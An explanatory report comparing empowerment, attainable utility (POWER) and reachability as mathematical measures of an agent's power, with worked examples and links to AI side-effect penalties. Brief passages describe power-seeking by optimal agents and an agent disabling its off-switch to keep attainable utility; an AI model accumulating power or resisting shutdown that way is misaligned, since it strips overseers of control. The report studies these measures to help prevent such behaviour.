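# Empowerment, attainable utility and reachability compared as measures of power

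## What do the three measures compute?

Power here means an agent's ability to shape its own future. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and whose choices can make a difference, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program playing a board game. Since 2005, several research groups have tried to measure this ability as a number that can be computed from a description of the agent's situation. Some wanted to know how organisms and robots might behave sensibly without a task. Others worked on AI safety and wanted to stop machines from doing irreversible damage or to prove that capable machines would tend to accumulate power.

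Empowerment measures, in bits, how much influence an agent's actions have on its future. Reachability describes which states the agent could still reach, how reliably and how soon. Attainable utility is the best result the agent could achieve for a given goal, and averaging it over many goals gives a measure of power. Newer related approaches include capability-based power and the dominance order. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define capability-based power by raising the probability of attaining each possible goal to an exponent, summing the results and taking the logarithm. The dominance order, which *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents alongside the numerical measures, is a ranking without numbers.

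### The common setting

All three families of measures can be defined in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

An agent stands in a hall with four doors. Each door leads to a different room, which the agent can never leave once it enters. The hall and the four rooms are the five states, and going through a door is an action that leads to the room behind it with probability 1. In one-step examples like this one, the outcome is the state the agent is in after its single action.

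A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state, possibly by choosing at random. "Take the second door" is a policy for the hall. In a larger world, a policy is a full plan with contingencies, because it covers every state the agent might reach.

A goal, or reward function, assigns each state a number, called the reward, that the agent would want to make large. The simplest kind is the indicator goal, which assigns 1 to one state and 0 to all others. Most goals concern more than one moment, which requires weighing present rewards against later ones. The standard way to do this is with a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps has a present value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

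Each of the three measures scores the agent's current state by taking a maximum over the things the agent could do. The goals are hypothetical, and the scores do not depend on what the agent actually wants or will do.

### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) objected that designers have to write a new utility function for every system and every task. They wanted one function that would apply to any creature with sensors and actuators, and they found hints of it in many places. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets its owner engage in more activities, and Othello players value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Each case involves a position from which one could do many different things. They conjectured that a drive towards such positions helps individuals survive even when nothing in particular needs doing.

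To put a number on this they used information theory, which needs three ideas. The entropy of an uncertain quantity is a measure of how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the agent in the hall picks one of the four doors uniformly at random, each room is equally likely to an onlooker, and the formula gives an entropy of 2 bits. The onlooker could identify the room with two yes-or-no questions. If the onlooker already knows the room, the entropy is 0.

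Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else. Between an action A and the next state S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once one knows the action. In the hall nothing remains, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits. Suppose instead that every door led to a room chosen by lottery, with the same odds behind each door. Knowing the door would then tell the onlooker nothing, and the mutual information would be 0, however many doors there were.

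There is a catch, which is that mutual information depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always takes the first door leaves no uncertainty about the room, so there is nothing for the action to reveal, and the mutual information is 0 even though the other three doors stand open. Channel capacity removes the dependence. It is the largest number of bits that a choice of inputs can convey through a noisy link to its outputs, and engineers know it as the limit on what a bad telephone line can carry. Klyubin and his co-authors treated the agent as the sender, its actions as the signal and its own later sensor reading as the message received. For a stretch of n steps starting from state s:

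Empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

The n-step empowerment of a state is the largest number of bits that the state reached after n actions can carry about the action sequence, across all probability distributions over sequences of n actions. These distributions are used only to score the starting state, and the agent isn't expected to choose its actions that way.

Extending the calculation from one action to several is simple, because a sequence can count as one compound action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with a world of three states and two actions, A and D. Over two steps the agent has the four compound actions AA, AD, DA and DD. In state 1, action A keeps the agent there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2, where taking A again never returns it directly to state 1. So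 an agent that starts in state 1 and takes AA ends in state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. Once all such probabilities have been calculated, the formula for a single action applies unchanged.

Finding the maximum is easy when there is no noise. Each action sequence then has one definite result, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and the agent reaches the maximum by making all the reachable states equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in *Empowerment*. For the hall that gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With noise there is generally no such shortcut, and one runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from an even spread over the actions and scores each action by how much its distribution of results differs from the average distribution. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential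 of its score, rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1, and repeats until the empowerment estimate settles. Jung and his co-authors informally describe the result as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states, in which a noisy option counts as a fraction of an option.

The original paper illustrates the definition with an agent on an endless grid that can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so over five steps it can reach 61 cells and its empowerment is about 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some routes, which lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits beside it. A pushable box raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. But if the agent can sense only its own position, the pushable box adds nothing and empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because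 the original definition counts only influence that the agent can perceive. The comparisons that follow mostly assume that the agent sees the whole state, so "sensor reading" and "state" mean the same thing.

### Reachability

Reachability is a much older and simpler notion, and in its crudest form it is a count of the places the agent can get to. The version that matters here comes from work on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot whose task is to carry a box across a room. Its designers don't want it to break the vases on the way, but they can't list in advance everything it shouldn't break. They can instead penalize it for putting states of the world out of reach. Breaking a vase would then be penalized because it puts every state with that vase intact out of reach.

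Their reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to arrive at y, and E stands for the expected value, the average over whatever chance is involved. If y is three steps away along a safe road and γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³ = 0.729. If there is no road at all, N is infinite and the reachability is 0. A state is always fully reachable from itself, so R(y; y) = 1. From this starting point one can work backwards: the reachability of y from any other state is γ times the best average, over the available actions, of its reachability from wherever the action leads.

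When γ is 1, delay is not penalized, and reachability is the agent's highest probability of ever reaching a given state under any policy.

Relative reachability is a penalty that compares the actual state with a baseline, typically the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. For every state, it takes the drop in reachability relative to the baseline, ignoring any gains, and then averages over all states. An earlier penalty applied when the agent could no longer return to the baseline. If there are 100 vases, that penalty reaches its maximum as soon as one is broken for good, and the agent then has no reason to spare the other 99. Averaging over states fixes this because the penalty keeps growing as more states become unreachable. In a world of ten states without discounting, the penalty is 0.2 for an action that makes two states unreachable and 0.6 for one that makes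 six unreachable.

Krakovna and her co-authors thus built a measure of damage, not of power. Dropping the baseline and summing R(x; y) over all states y turns it into a measure of power. A state x then scores high if the agent can reach many states from it quickly and reliably.

That total combines speed and certainty. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025), which is about how much control people feel they have, looks at a single step, so speed drops out. It counts reachable states in two ways. Possible reachability is the number of states the agent could reach with positive probability, and certain reachability is the number it could reach with probability 1. The paper also uses a graded measure for each state, the highest probability that any available action gives it. Adding these probabilities over all states gives summed reachability,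 which falls between the two counts.

The reachability measures differ in a second hall, where the left door leads to the garden and the right door leads to the cellar or the attic with equal probability. The agent can reach three outcomes, so possible reachability is 3. It can reach only the garden with certainty, so certain reachability is 1. The highest probability of reaching each outcome is 1 for the garden and ½ each for the cellar and attic, so summed reachability is 2. With γ at 0.9 and one step to each outcome, discounted reachability is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, excluding the hall itself, where the agent already is.

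Possible, certain and summed reachability are all 4 in the original hall with four dependable doors, and the discounted total is 3.6.

### Attainable utility and POWER

Attainable utility grew out of the same worry about side effects. According to Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), an account of the two approaches for general readers, Alexander Turner generalised a penalty on lost access to states into a penalty on lost ability to pursue reward functions. His first version, in a blog post, was less modest than the published ones and used all computable utility functions, with weights that depended on their complexity.

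For a single goal R, the attainable utility of a state is the best expected value the agent could achieve for that goal from there:

AU(s; R) = max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the present state s and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. Textbooks on reinforcement learning know this as the optimal value function. The new part is the use. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagined a factory robot with a badly written reward function that leads it to wreck expensive equipment. The designers notice and fix the reward function, but by then the equipment is gone and the corrected robot cannot do its job. If the robot had kept its ability to pursue a broad set of other goals, it would probably have kept its ability to pursue the right one too, even though nobody had yet told it what the right one was.

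The attainable utility penalty for an action is the sum, over a set of auxiliary goals, of the absolute change in attainable utility compared with doing nothing. This sum is divided by a scale factor, multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the agent's ordinary reward. In trials on small grid worlds, each auxiliary goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The trials used thirty such goals by default, but as few as five were enough. Unlike relative reachability, the penalty covers gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off has almost no attainable utility left, so disabling the off-switch would raise its attainable utility, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that.

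A measure of power has to use the level of attainable utility, not changes in it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) needed a definition of power to prove, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, that in a broad class of MDPs most goals make it optimal to keep options open. They adopted the dispositional view from philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The natural formula is the average attainable utility over a goal distribution, which weights each possible goal by its probability.

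The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. And it grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, because the agent goes on collecting rewards more or less forever. Turner and his co-authors repaired both:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [AU(s; R) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, and the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, normalizes the discounted sum of later rewards. A reward of 1 at every later step would add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor is the inverse of this total. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step, with more weight on the near future, under the best policy for each goal. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

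Calculating attainable utility requires a distribution over goals, and two are common. With independent uniform goals, each state's reward is drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. With indicator goals, each goal is to reach a single target state.

In the four-door hall, the agent can achieve the indicator goal for any of the four rooms by walking through the right door, which gives it a reward of 1. If only the outcome's reward counts, attainable utility is 1 for each goal, so the average is 1.

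With independent uniform goals, each room's worth is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent, who knows all four values, takes the best room. The chance that a single draw falls below some level x is x, so the chance that all four do is x⁴, and the chance that the best exceeds x is 1 − x⁴. The average of the best is the area under that curve between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/5 = 4/5. The same argument for n doors gives n/(n + 1), which agrees with the two cases that Turner et al. report, ½ for a state with no way out and ⅔ for a free choice between two places. Because the agent stays in its room, it collects the same reward at every later step, so POWER is 4/5 whatever the discount rate.

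The table shows how the numbers grow with the number of doors, when every door is dependable and leads to its own room.

| Doors | Empowerment (bits) | Reachable outcomes | POWER, independent uniform goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8/9 |

Doubling the number of doors adds one bit to empowerment and doubles the count of outcomes. Each doubling raises POWER by less than the one before, because the best of four random rooms is already fairly good. An agent with a single door has no choice, so its empowerment is 0 bits, but its POWER is ½ because the one room it can go to is worth ½ on average.

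### Where the constructions differ

The hall is too simple to show most of the choices that went into the formulas. Four of those choices matter for the rest of the report.

One difference is whether the agent's actions are fixed in advance (open-loop) or can depend on what has happened so far (closed-loop). The original empowerment formula is open-loop, and Salge and his co-authors note that most empowerment calculations up to 2013 were too, largely because the mathematics is easier. Reachability and attainable utility are defined over policies, so they are closed-loop. This difference can determine whether an agent has any empowerment. Suppose a gust of wind first blows the agent east or west with equal chance. In the east, pressing "up" leads to the garden and "down" to the cellar; in the west, the buttons are swapped. An agent that must choose its button beforehand ends up in the garden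 half the time whichever it picks, so the original formula gives 0 bits. An agent that can look first can choose the garden or the cellar, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Capdepuy's closed-loop version of empowerment, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) takes as its starting point, replaces mutual information with directed information. Directed information is the sum, over time steps, of the information that the actions so far provide about the next state, given everything that came before. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) compared the open-loop and closed-loop forms in a grid world with a risk of being reset. At the centre of the grid, the open-loop figure shrank quickly as the allowed action sequences got longer, while the closed-loop figure grew with the square of the length.

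Another choice is whether to measure the end state or the whole path. Klyubin and his co-authors read the sensor once, after the last action. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies the closed-loop form to the entire sequence of states and notes that the result is never lower than the open-loop or end-state forms. Attainable utility adds up rewards along the path. Reachability takes no account of what happens after the first arrival.

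Suppose an agent is on a bench beside a cold lake. It can stay there or go for a swim, but after one step in the water it must return to the bench. A warm lake is the same except that the agent may also remain in the water. Starting from the bench, the agent can end up in either of two places at any horizon, so end-state empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. Reachability is also the same, because each lake is one step away. Whole-path empowerment differs, because over two steps the cold lake allows three paths (1.58 bits) and the warm lake allows four (2 bits). POWER differs too. Turner and his co-authors work out two states with exactly this structure, and with independent uniform goals and a discount rate of 0.9, their formulas give 0.59 for the cold lake and 0.67 for the warm one. The cold lake's value is lower because an agent whose goal favors being in the water can be there only every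 other step.

Empowerment has a fixed horizon of n steps, whereas reachability and attainable utility usually have a discount rate, which gradually reduces the weight of more distant states. With n = 5, a state five steps away counts in full and one six steps away does not count. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state five steps away keeps 59 per cent of its weight, one six steps away 53 per cent, and one twenty steps away 12 per cent. Whoever does the calculation is free to choose the horizon or the discount rate.

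The measures also differ in whether they need a goal. Attainable utility cannot be computed without a goal or a goal distribution. Reachability needs only a list of states to count, although Krakovna and her co-authors suggest that in practice one might give some states more weight than others. The formula for empowerment contains no goals, and its inventors considered its main advantage to be that it does not depend on the task or on what the states and actions mean.

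## When must all three rank two states the same way?

When the agent takes one action and there is no noise, as in the halls with dependable doors, all three measures rise with the number n of distinct outcomes, so they rank any two such states the same way. Attainable utility rises with n even if rewards aren't uniformly distributed. As long as each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, one more reachable room raises the expected best reward unless the rewards are constant. With equally weighted indicator goals, average attainable utility is n divided by the number of rooms in the world.

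The three measures must give the same order for individual states, but their averages over several states can still differ in order. Suppose an agent can enter a hall with four doors, or toss a coin that sends it to a hall with one door or a hall with eight. The coin toss gives more reachable rooms on average (4.5 against 4), but less empowerment (1.5 bits against 2) and less POWER (0.69 against 0.80). An agent that picks actions by the expected score of the next state would therefore toss the coin under reachability and enter the four-door hall under the other two measures. Turner and colleagues use such an expectation to define power-seeking actions.

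Agreement also depends on the goal distribution treating all outcomes alike. For example, a distribution might draw the value of a treasury uniformly from 0.8 to 1 and the value of each of two broom cupboards uniformly from 0 to 0.2, all independently. A hall whose only door leads to the treasury then has an average attainable utility of 0.9, while a hall with doors to both cupboards has ⅔ × 0.2, or about 0.13. Attainable utility ranks the first hall higher, but empowerment (1 bit against 0) and the count of reachable rooms (two against one) rank the second hall higher.

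An uneven goal distribution can also make choice worthless. If every goal values the two cupboards equally, the second cupboard door adds a bit of empowerment but no attainable utility. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about adapting to a reward function that the agent learns only later. High empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt if the possible reward functions are spread evenly in all directions, but otherwise a state with high empowerment may allow none.

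### When one state offers everything another does

A stronger relation between states settles the ranking for every goal at once. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines it with feasible sets. In a one-step example, each action gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and an agent that picks its action at random can also produce any mixture of these distributions. The feasible set contains every distribution the agent can produce. With three outcomes, it is a region inside a triangle, where each corner represents getting one outcome for certain.

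For longer horizons, Oberman uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state s′ taking each action a′:

f(s′, a′) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γᵗ P(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′)

A policy's value for any goal is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, divided by 1 − γ. Attainable utility is therefore the largest such value over the feasible set.

In the dominance order, state x ranks at least as high as state y if the feasible set of x contains that of y. This holds exactly when the agent can do at least as well from x as from y for every possible goal. If the feasible set of x contains that of y, the agent can do at least as well from x because every distribution available from y is also available from x. Conversely, suppose that y allows some distribution p that x doesn't. The feasible set of x is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, so a flat boundary can separate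 it from p. The boundary gives each outcome a weight, and p scores higher under these weights than anything available from x. If the weights are used as rewards, the agent can do better from y than from x.

In one example, a hall has two doors. The left door leads to the garden or the attic with equal chance, and the right door leads to the cellar or the attic with equal chance. Another hall has a single door, which leads to the garden or the cellar with equal chance. An agent in the two-door hall ends up in the attic half the time whatever it does, so it can't reproduce the single door's lottery. The separating goal assigns 1 to the garden and the cellar and 0 to the attic. Its attainable utility is 1 in the one-door hall and ½ in the two-door hall.

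All three measures still rank the two-door hall higher. Its empowerment is 0.5 bits against 0, its summed reachability is 1.5 against 1, and its average attainable utility with independent uniform goals is 0.58 against 0.50. Dominance is sufficient for the measures to agree, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

### Why extra options never lower the score

A measure is monotone if it never falls when the feasible set grows. Oberman points out that monotone measures can't rank a pair of states in opposite orders if the dominance order ranks that pair. All three families are monotone, for slightly different reasons.

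Enlarging the feasible set can't worsen the best result for any goal, so attainable utility, which averages these results over goals, can't fall. The same argument applies to summed reachability, because new options can't lower the highest probability of reaching the garden, or of reaching the cellar. It also applies to possible and certain reachability. Capability-based power can't fall either if each goal's attainability is defined as the best available probability of achieving it, since Heitzig and Potham require power to increase strictly with the attainability of each goal.

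Extra actions can't lower empowerment, because it is a maximum over action distributions and the agent can give the extra actions probability 0. If the larger feasible set comes from different actions, the agent can imitate each old action with a random mixture of new ones. Random mixing can't add information, so the new actions must carry at least as many bits as the old ones. Ji and colleagues define empowerment over policies, observe the state at a random stopping time, and show that empowerment then measures the information-theoretic radius of the region of distributions the agent can reach. A region can't have a larger radius than one that contains it, so enlarging the region can't lower empowerment.

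The table compares a hall whose two doors always lead to the garden and the cellar, respectively, with one whose doors lead to the wrong place one time in ten. The reliable hall dominates because an agent there can imitate an unreliable door by randomly choosing the other door one time in ten.

| Measure | Dependable doors | Wrong room 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
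| Summed reachability | 2 | 1.8 |
| Possible reachability | 2 | 2 |
| Certain reachability | 2 | 0 |
| Average attainable utility, independent uniform goals | 0.67 | 0.63 |

No measure reverses the order, but possible reachability gives a tie, and empowerment can too. Suppose an agent has three doors, one each for the attic, the garden and the cellar. Each door leads to its own room with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two with probability 0.1. A fourth door is then added that leads to the garden or the cellar with equal probability and never to the attic. An agent that only wants to avoid the attic now always succeeds, where before it succeeded nine times in ten. Empowerment stays at 0.66 bits because the best way of sending information through the doors never uses the new one. Summed reachability stays at 2.4. Average attainable utility with independent uniform goals rises only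 from 0.675 to 0.677.

Attainable utility always rises when the feasible set grows, if the goal distribution is broad enough. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls a distribution over utility functions "regular" if it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small. With a larger feasible set, at least one goal can be achieved better, and so can all goals sufficiently close to it. A regular distribution gives those goals some weight, so the average goes up.

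Monotonicity can fail for two common variants, one of which is open-loop empowerment. In the example of the gust of wind, the agent could choose the garden or the cellar only if it looked before pressing a button. In another state, a switch sends the agent to the room of its choice three times in four. The windy state dominates when judged by the final room, since an agent that looks first can reach either room for certain. But open-loop empowerment is 0 bits in the windy state and 0.19 bits at the switch. The argument for empowerment therefore needs the closed-loop form whenever the agent can react to events.

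The other variant measures how well a limited agent would do. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to a first end state, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. A neighbouring state has just two end states, and half the actions lead to each. With independent uniform goals, an ideal agent has more POWER in the state with three end states (¾) than in its neighbour (⅔). An agent that can't realistically find the two rare actions has only ½ in the state with three end states, less than it has in the neighbouring state. Extra options can't hurt an agent that always finds the best one, but they can hurt a weaker agent by making good options harder to find.

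### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Oberman describes the dominance order as "Blackwell-type", after David Blackwell's work in the 1950s on comparing experiments. An experiment here is anything that gives a noisy signal about an unknown fact, such as a medical test. One test is at least as informative as another if adding random errors to its results would reproduce the other test. By the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, stated in *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels* (2020), this is true exactly when the first test allows an expected loss at least as low as the second does, for every set of prior probabilities and every loss function.

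Blackwell's comparison adds noise to a channel's output, whereas in the dominance order an agent imitates a weaker state by randomizing its action, which is the input. Nasser (2017) studied input randomization for communication channels in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*. The two channels must share their outputs but may have different inputs, which suits two states that offer different actions in the same world. Nasser proved that one channel can imitate another by randomizing its inputs exactly when the convex hull of its output distributions contains the other's. In a one-step example, this condition is equivalent to the dominance order.

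Nasser also proved a counterpart to Blackwell's theorem. A decoder is a rule for guessing the sender's message from the output. One channel's region contains another's exactly when the first channel gives at least as high a probability of a correct guess for every decoder and every distribution over messages. Each message corresponds to a goal, since the sender wants outputs that lead the decoder to guess it. The probability of a correct guess is therefore an average attainable utility.

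### Pairs the order leaves unranked

A ranking that must hold for every goal leaves most pairs of states unranked. In Oberman's example, a wealthy person can't leave the house and a poor person can travel, so each can do things the other can't. Similarly, a hall with a thousand dependable doors doesn't dominate a hall with one door if that door leads to a room that none of the thousand lead to.

Comparable pairs quickly become rare as the number of possible rooms grows. If each of two halls has a random selection of dependable doors, with every non-empty selection equally likely, one hall's selection contains the other's about 51 per cent of the time with four possible rooms. This falls to 11 per cent with ten rooms and 0.6 per cent with twenty.

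Tarsney argues that any notion of power that is useful for a very wide range of final goals must leave some pairs of options unranked. He uses finite decision trees and arbitrary utility functions over final outcomes, and compares positions by the lotteries they make available. A measure that gives every state a number ranks the remaining pairs by adding something, such as a goal distribution or a rule for counting outcomes. Two monotone measures can contradict each other only on those pairs.

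### Dropping the present state and renaming outcomes

Taken literally, Oberman's feasible sets never rank two different states of the same world, because they include the time the agent spends in its starting state. An agent whose only goal is to be in the garden does best by starting there. From anywhere else it needs at least one step to get there, so its attainable utility is at most γ times as high. Every state is therefore better than every other state for at least one goal. The problem doesn't arise in Oberman's main result, which compares a person in the same state at different levels of reliance on an AI adviser.

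POWER already leaves out the reward of the present state, and leaving that state out of the feasible sets too restores much of the ordering. For example, an agent in either the original four-door hall or the garden behind one of its doors can spend every step after the present one in the garden. From the hall it can choose three other rooms instead, so the hall now dominates the garden.

If a corridor lies between the hall and the garden, an agent that wants to be in the garden gets there a step late from the hall, so the hall loses its advantage for that agent. The delay matters less and less as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For that case, Turner and colleagues use the share of time the agent spends in each state over the long run. By this measure, a state ranks at least as high as any state the agent can reach from it with certainty, because the agent can go to that second state and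 then do whatever it would have done had it started there.

When two halls lead to entirely different rooms, neither set of rooms contains the other. The halls can still be compared by renaming outcomes if the goal distribution is symmetric, which Tarsney defines as any assignment of utilities to outcomes being exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. Independent uniform goals and equally weighted indicator goals both qualify. Renaming then leaves average attainable utility unchanged, so if one feasible set contains a renamed copy of another, its average is at least as high. For goal distributions without this symmetry, Turner and his co-authors prove only that "most" reshuffled versions of the distribution agree with this ranking, in a sense that allows ties.

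Empowerment and summed reachability do not depend on how outcomes are named. Empowerment is also consistent with a broader order introduced by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) describes this order, in which one channel ranks at least as high as another if it can imitate the other by randomizing inputs and outputs. This includes renaming outputs or making them harder to tell apart.

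Renaming explains why the measures always agreed in the noiseless one-step case. A set of five dependable doors contains a renamed copy of any set of four, whichever rooms they lead to, so every pair is comparable. With noise, two sets may not be comparable. Two perfectly dependable doors let the agent reach a chosen room with certainty, which the three 80-per-cent doors described earlier never do, but the three doors lead to more rooms, so neither feasible set contains a copy of the other. Empowerment is higher for the two dependable doors, at 1 bit against 0.66. Summed reachability is higher for the three unreliable ones, at 2.4 against 2, and so is average attainable utility with independent uniform goals, at 0.675 against 0.667.

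## Is reachability a special case of attainable utility?

Discounted reachability is attainable utility for one set of goals. The counts of possible and certain outcomes are not attainable utility for any set of goals, except in worlds without noise.

Take a goal that pays 1 when the agent first arrives at a state y and then ends. If the agent arrives after N steps, discounting reduces the reward to γᴺ, and if it never arrives it gets nothing. The attainable utility of state x for this goal is therefore the highest expected value of γᴺ under any policy, which is exactly how Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y). Giving every such goal the same weight yields

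average over y of AU(x; arrive at y) = (1/|S|) × sum over y of R(x; y)

where |S| is the number of states in the world. This number is the same wherever the agent stands, so average attainable utility over these goals ranks states exactly as total reachability does.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) started from the goals instead. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they imagined that an agent will receive an unknown second task in the same environment after it finishes its current one. Each possible second task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. They rewarded the agent for its average optimal value over these tasks.

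A one-step example has no delay to discount, so attainable utility for an indicator goal is the highest probability of reaching its target with any action. The average over indicator goals, one for each outcome, is then summed reachability divided by the number of outcomes. For the hall where one door leads to the garden and the other leads to the cellar or the attic with equal chance, the average is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = ⅔.

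### When the goal pays on every visit

The goal has to end on arrival because an ordinary reward function gives reward at every step the agent spends in a state. If the agent can stay at the target, its total discounted reward is γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + … = γᴺ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ recovers the reachability. If it can't stay, the rescaled reward differs from the reachability.

The water of the cold lake, for example, is one step from the bench, so its reachability at a discount rate of 0.9 is 0.9. But the agent can be in the water only every other step, so a goal that gives a reward of 1 on every visit has a value of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 0.47, after the same multiplication by 0.1. For the warm lake, both figures are 0.9.

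Rewarding every visit instead of only the first can reverse a ranking. Suppose one road leads in one step to a village that the agent can pass through only once, and another leads in three steps to a town where it can stay. The village has the higher reachability, at 0.9 against 0.73. If every visit is rewarded, the town scores higher, at 0.73 against 0.09.

Papers don't always state this condition. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of ways to limit an AI's effects on the world, equate reachability with the optimal value of an indicator reward without mentioning an ending. Krakovna and colleagues do say that attainable utility generalizes their measure only if the agent can't reach the target again in the same episode. But in an appendix to the same paper, they equate reachability with a version that gives a reward at every step, and in the proof they count the agent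 as being at the target from its first arrival onwards.

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues used ordinary indicator rewards and capped the resulting values at 1. Capping the values at every step of the calculation works as well as ending the episode when the agent reaches the target, because the cap keeps the target's value at 1 however often the agent could return.

The same distinction exists for an agent that follows a fixed policy. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) describes the successor representation, which adds up the discounted time the agent will spend in each state, and the first-occupancy representation, which counts only the first arrival. Reachability is the highest first-occupancy value that any policy achieves. But POWER counts every visit and excludes the present state, so POWER with indicator goals isn't quite average reachability.

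### Why possible reachability doesn't fit

Suppose a hall has a single door that leads to the garden or the cellar, depending on a coin toss. Its possible reachability is 2. A second hall has one door that always leads to the garden, and a third has one that always leads to the cellar, so each has a possible reachability of 1.

The agent has no choices in any of the three halls. For every goal, the value of the coin-toss hall is the average of the garden's value and the cellar's value, so it lies halfway between the values of the other two halls. This stays true after averaging over goals, whatever their weights. Possible reachability ranks the coin-toss hall above both of the others, so it can't be attainable utility under any goal distribution, or any order-preserving rescaling of it.

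Certain reachability fails in the opposite direction. It is 0 for the coin-toss hall and 1 for each of the other two, so it ranks the coin toss below both of its possible results. Summed reachability is 1 in all three halls, which is correct if every outcome matters equally.

The argument also holds over longer horizons. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines feasible sets using shares of discounted time. If chance alone decides between two futures, the resulting shares are the probability-weighted average of the shares in each future, and the value for every goal is averaged in the same way.

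Capability-based power isn't an average of attainable utilities either, for the same reason. Heitzig and Potham want power to rise when attainability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. With an exponent of 2 and one goal per room, the sum inside their logarithm is ¼ + ¼ = ½ for the coin-toss hall and 1 for each of the others.

### What indicator goals leave out

Under an indicator goal, the second-best outcome earns nothing, and this can change which of two states ranks higher. For example, suppose two halls lead to the same three rooms. The first hall has dependable doors to two of the rooms. The second has a door for each room, but each door leads to its own room 70 per cent of the time and to each of the other two 15 per cent of the time. With indicator goals, average attainable utility is 0.67 in the first hall and 0.70 in the second. If each room's reward is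 instead drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the averages are 0.67 and 0.64, so the first hall ranks higher.

One time in three, the agent can't reach its favorite room through the dependable doors. An indicator goal then gives no reward, but an agent with graded preferences can still go to its second favorite, which is worth ½ on average. Both goal distributions treat the three rooms alike, so the results differ only because graded preferences give some value to a second choice and indicator goals give none.

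Under indicator goals, interchangeable states also count as separate targets. Krakovna and colleagues describe a world with two vases that the agent can break. It has four states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, and both broken. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach two of the four states, the one with both intact and the one with only the first intact, so the relative reachability penalty without discounting is ½. Breaking the second vase then puts one more state out of reach and adds only ¼ to the penalty.

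An owner who needs just one vase for flowers would judge this differently. The goal "at least one vase is intact" can still be fully achieved after the first vase breaks, but not after the second does. The second breakage is also worse under independent uniform goals, even though they are unrelated to flowers. If the agent is patient enough to care only about the state it ends up in, average attainable utility falls from 0.80 to 0.67 when the first vase breaks and from 0.67 to 0.50 when the second does.

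Krakovna and colleagues defended indicator goals in their 2020 paper by arguing that complex tasks often break down into simple ones. If an agent avoids breaking two different vases, it can also carry out a task that involves both. This argument works for goals that need both vases, but not for goals that either vase would satisfy. The error may be tolerable in a penalty, where it only makes the agent more careful than necessary, but a measure of power must reflect the size of the loss accurately.

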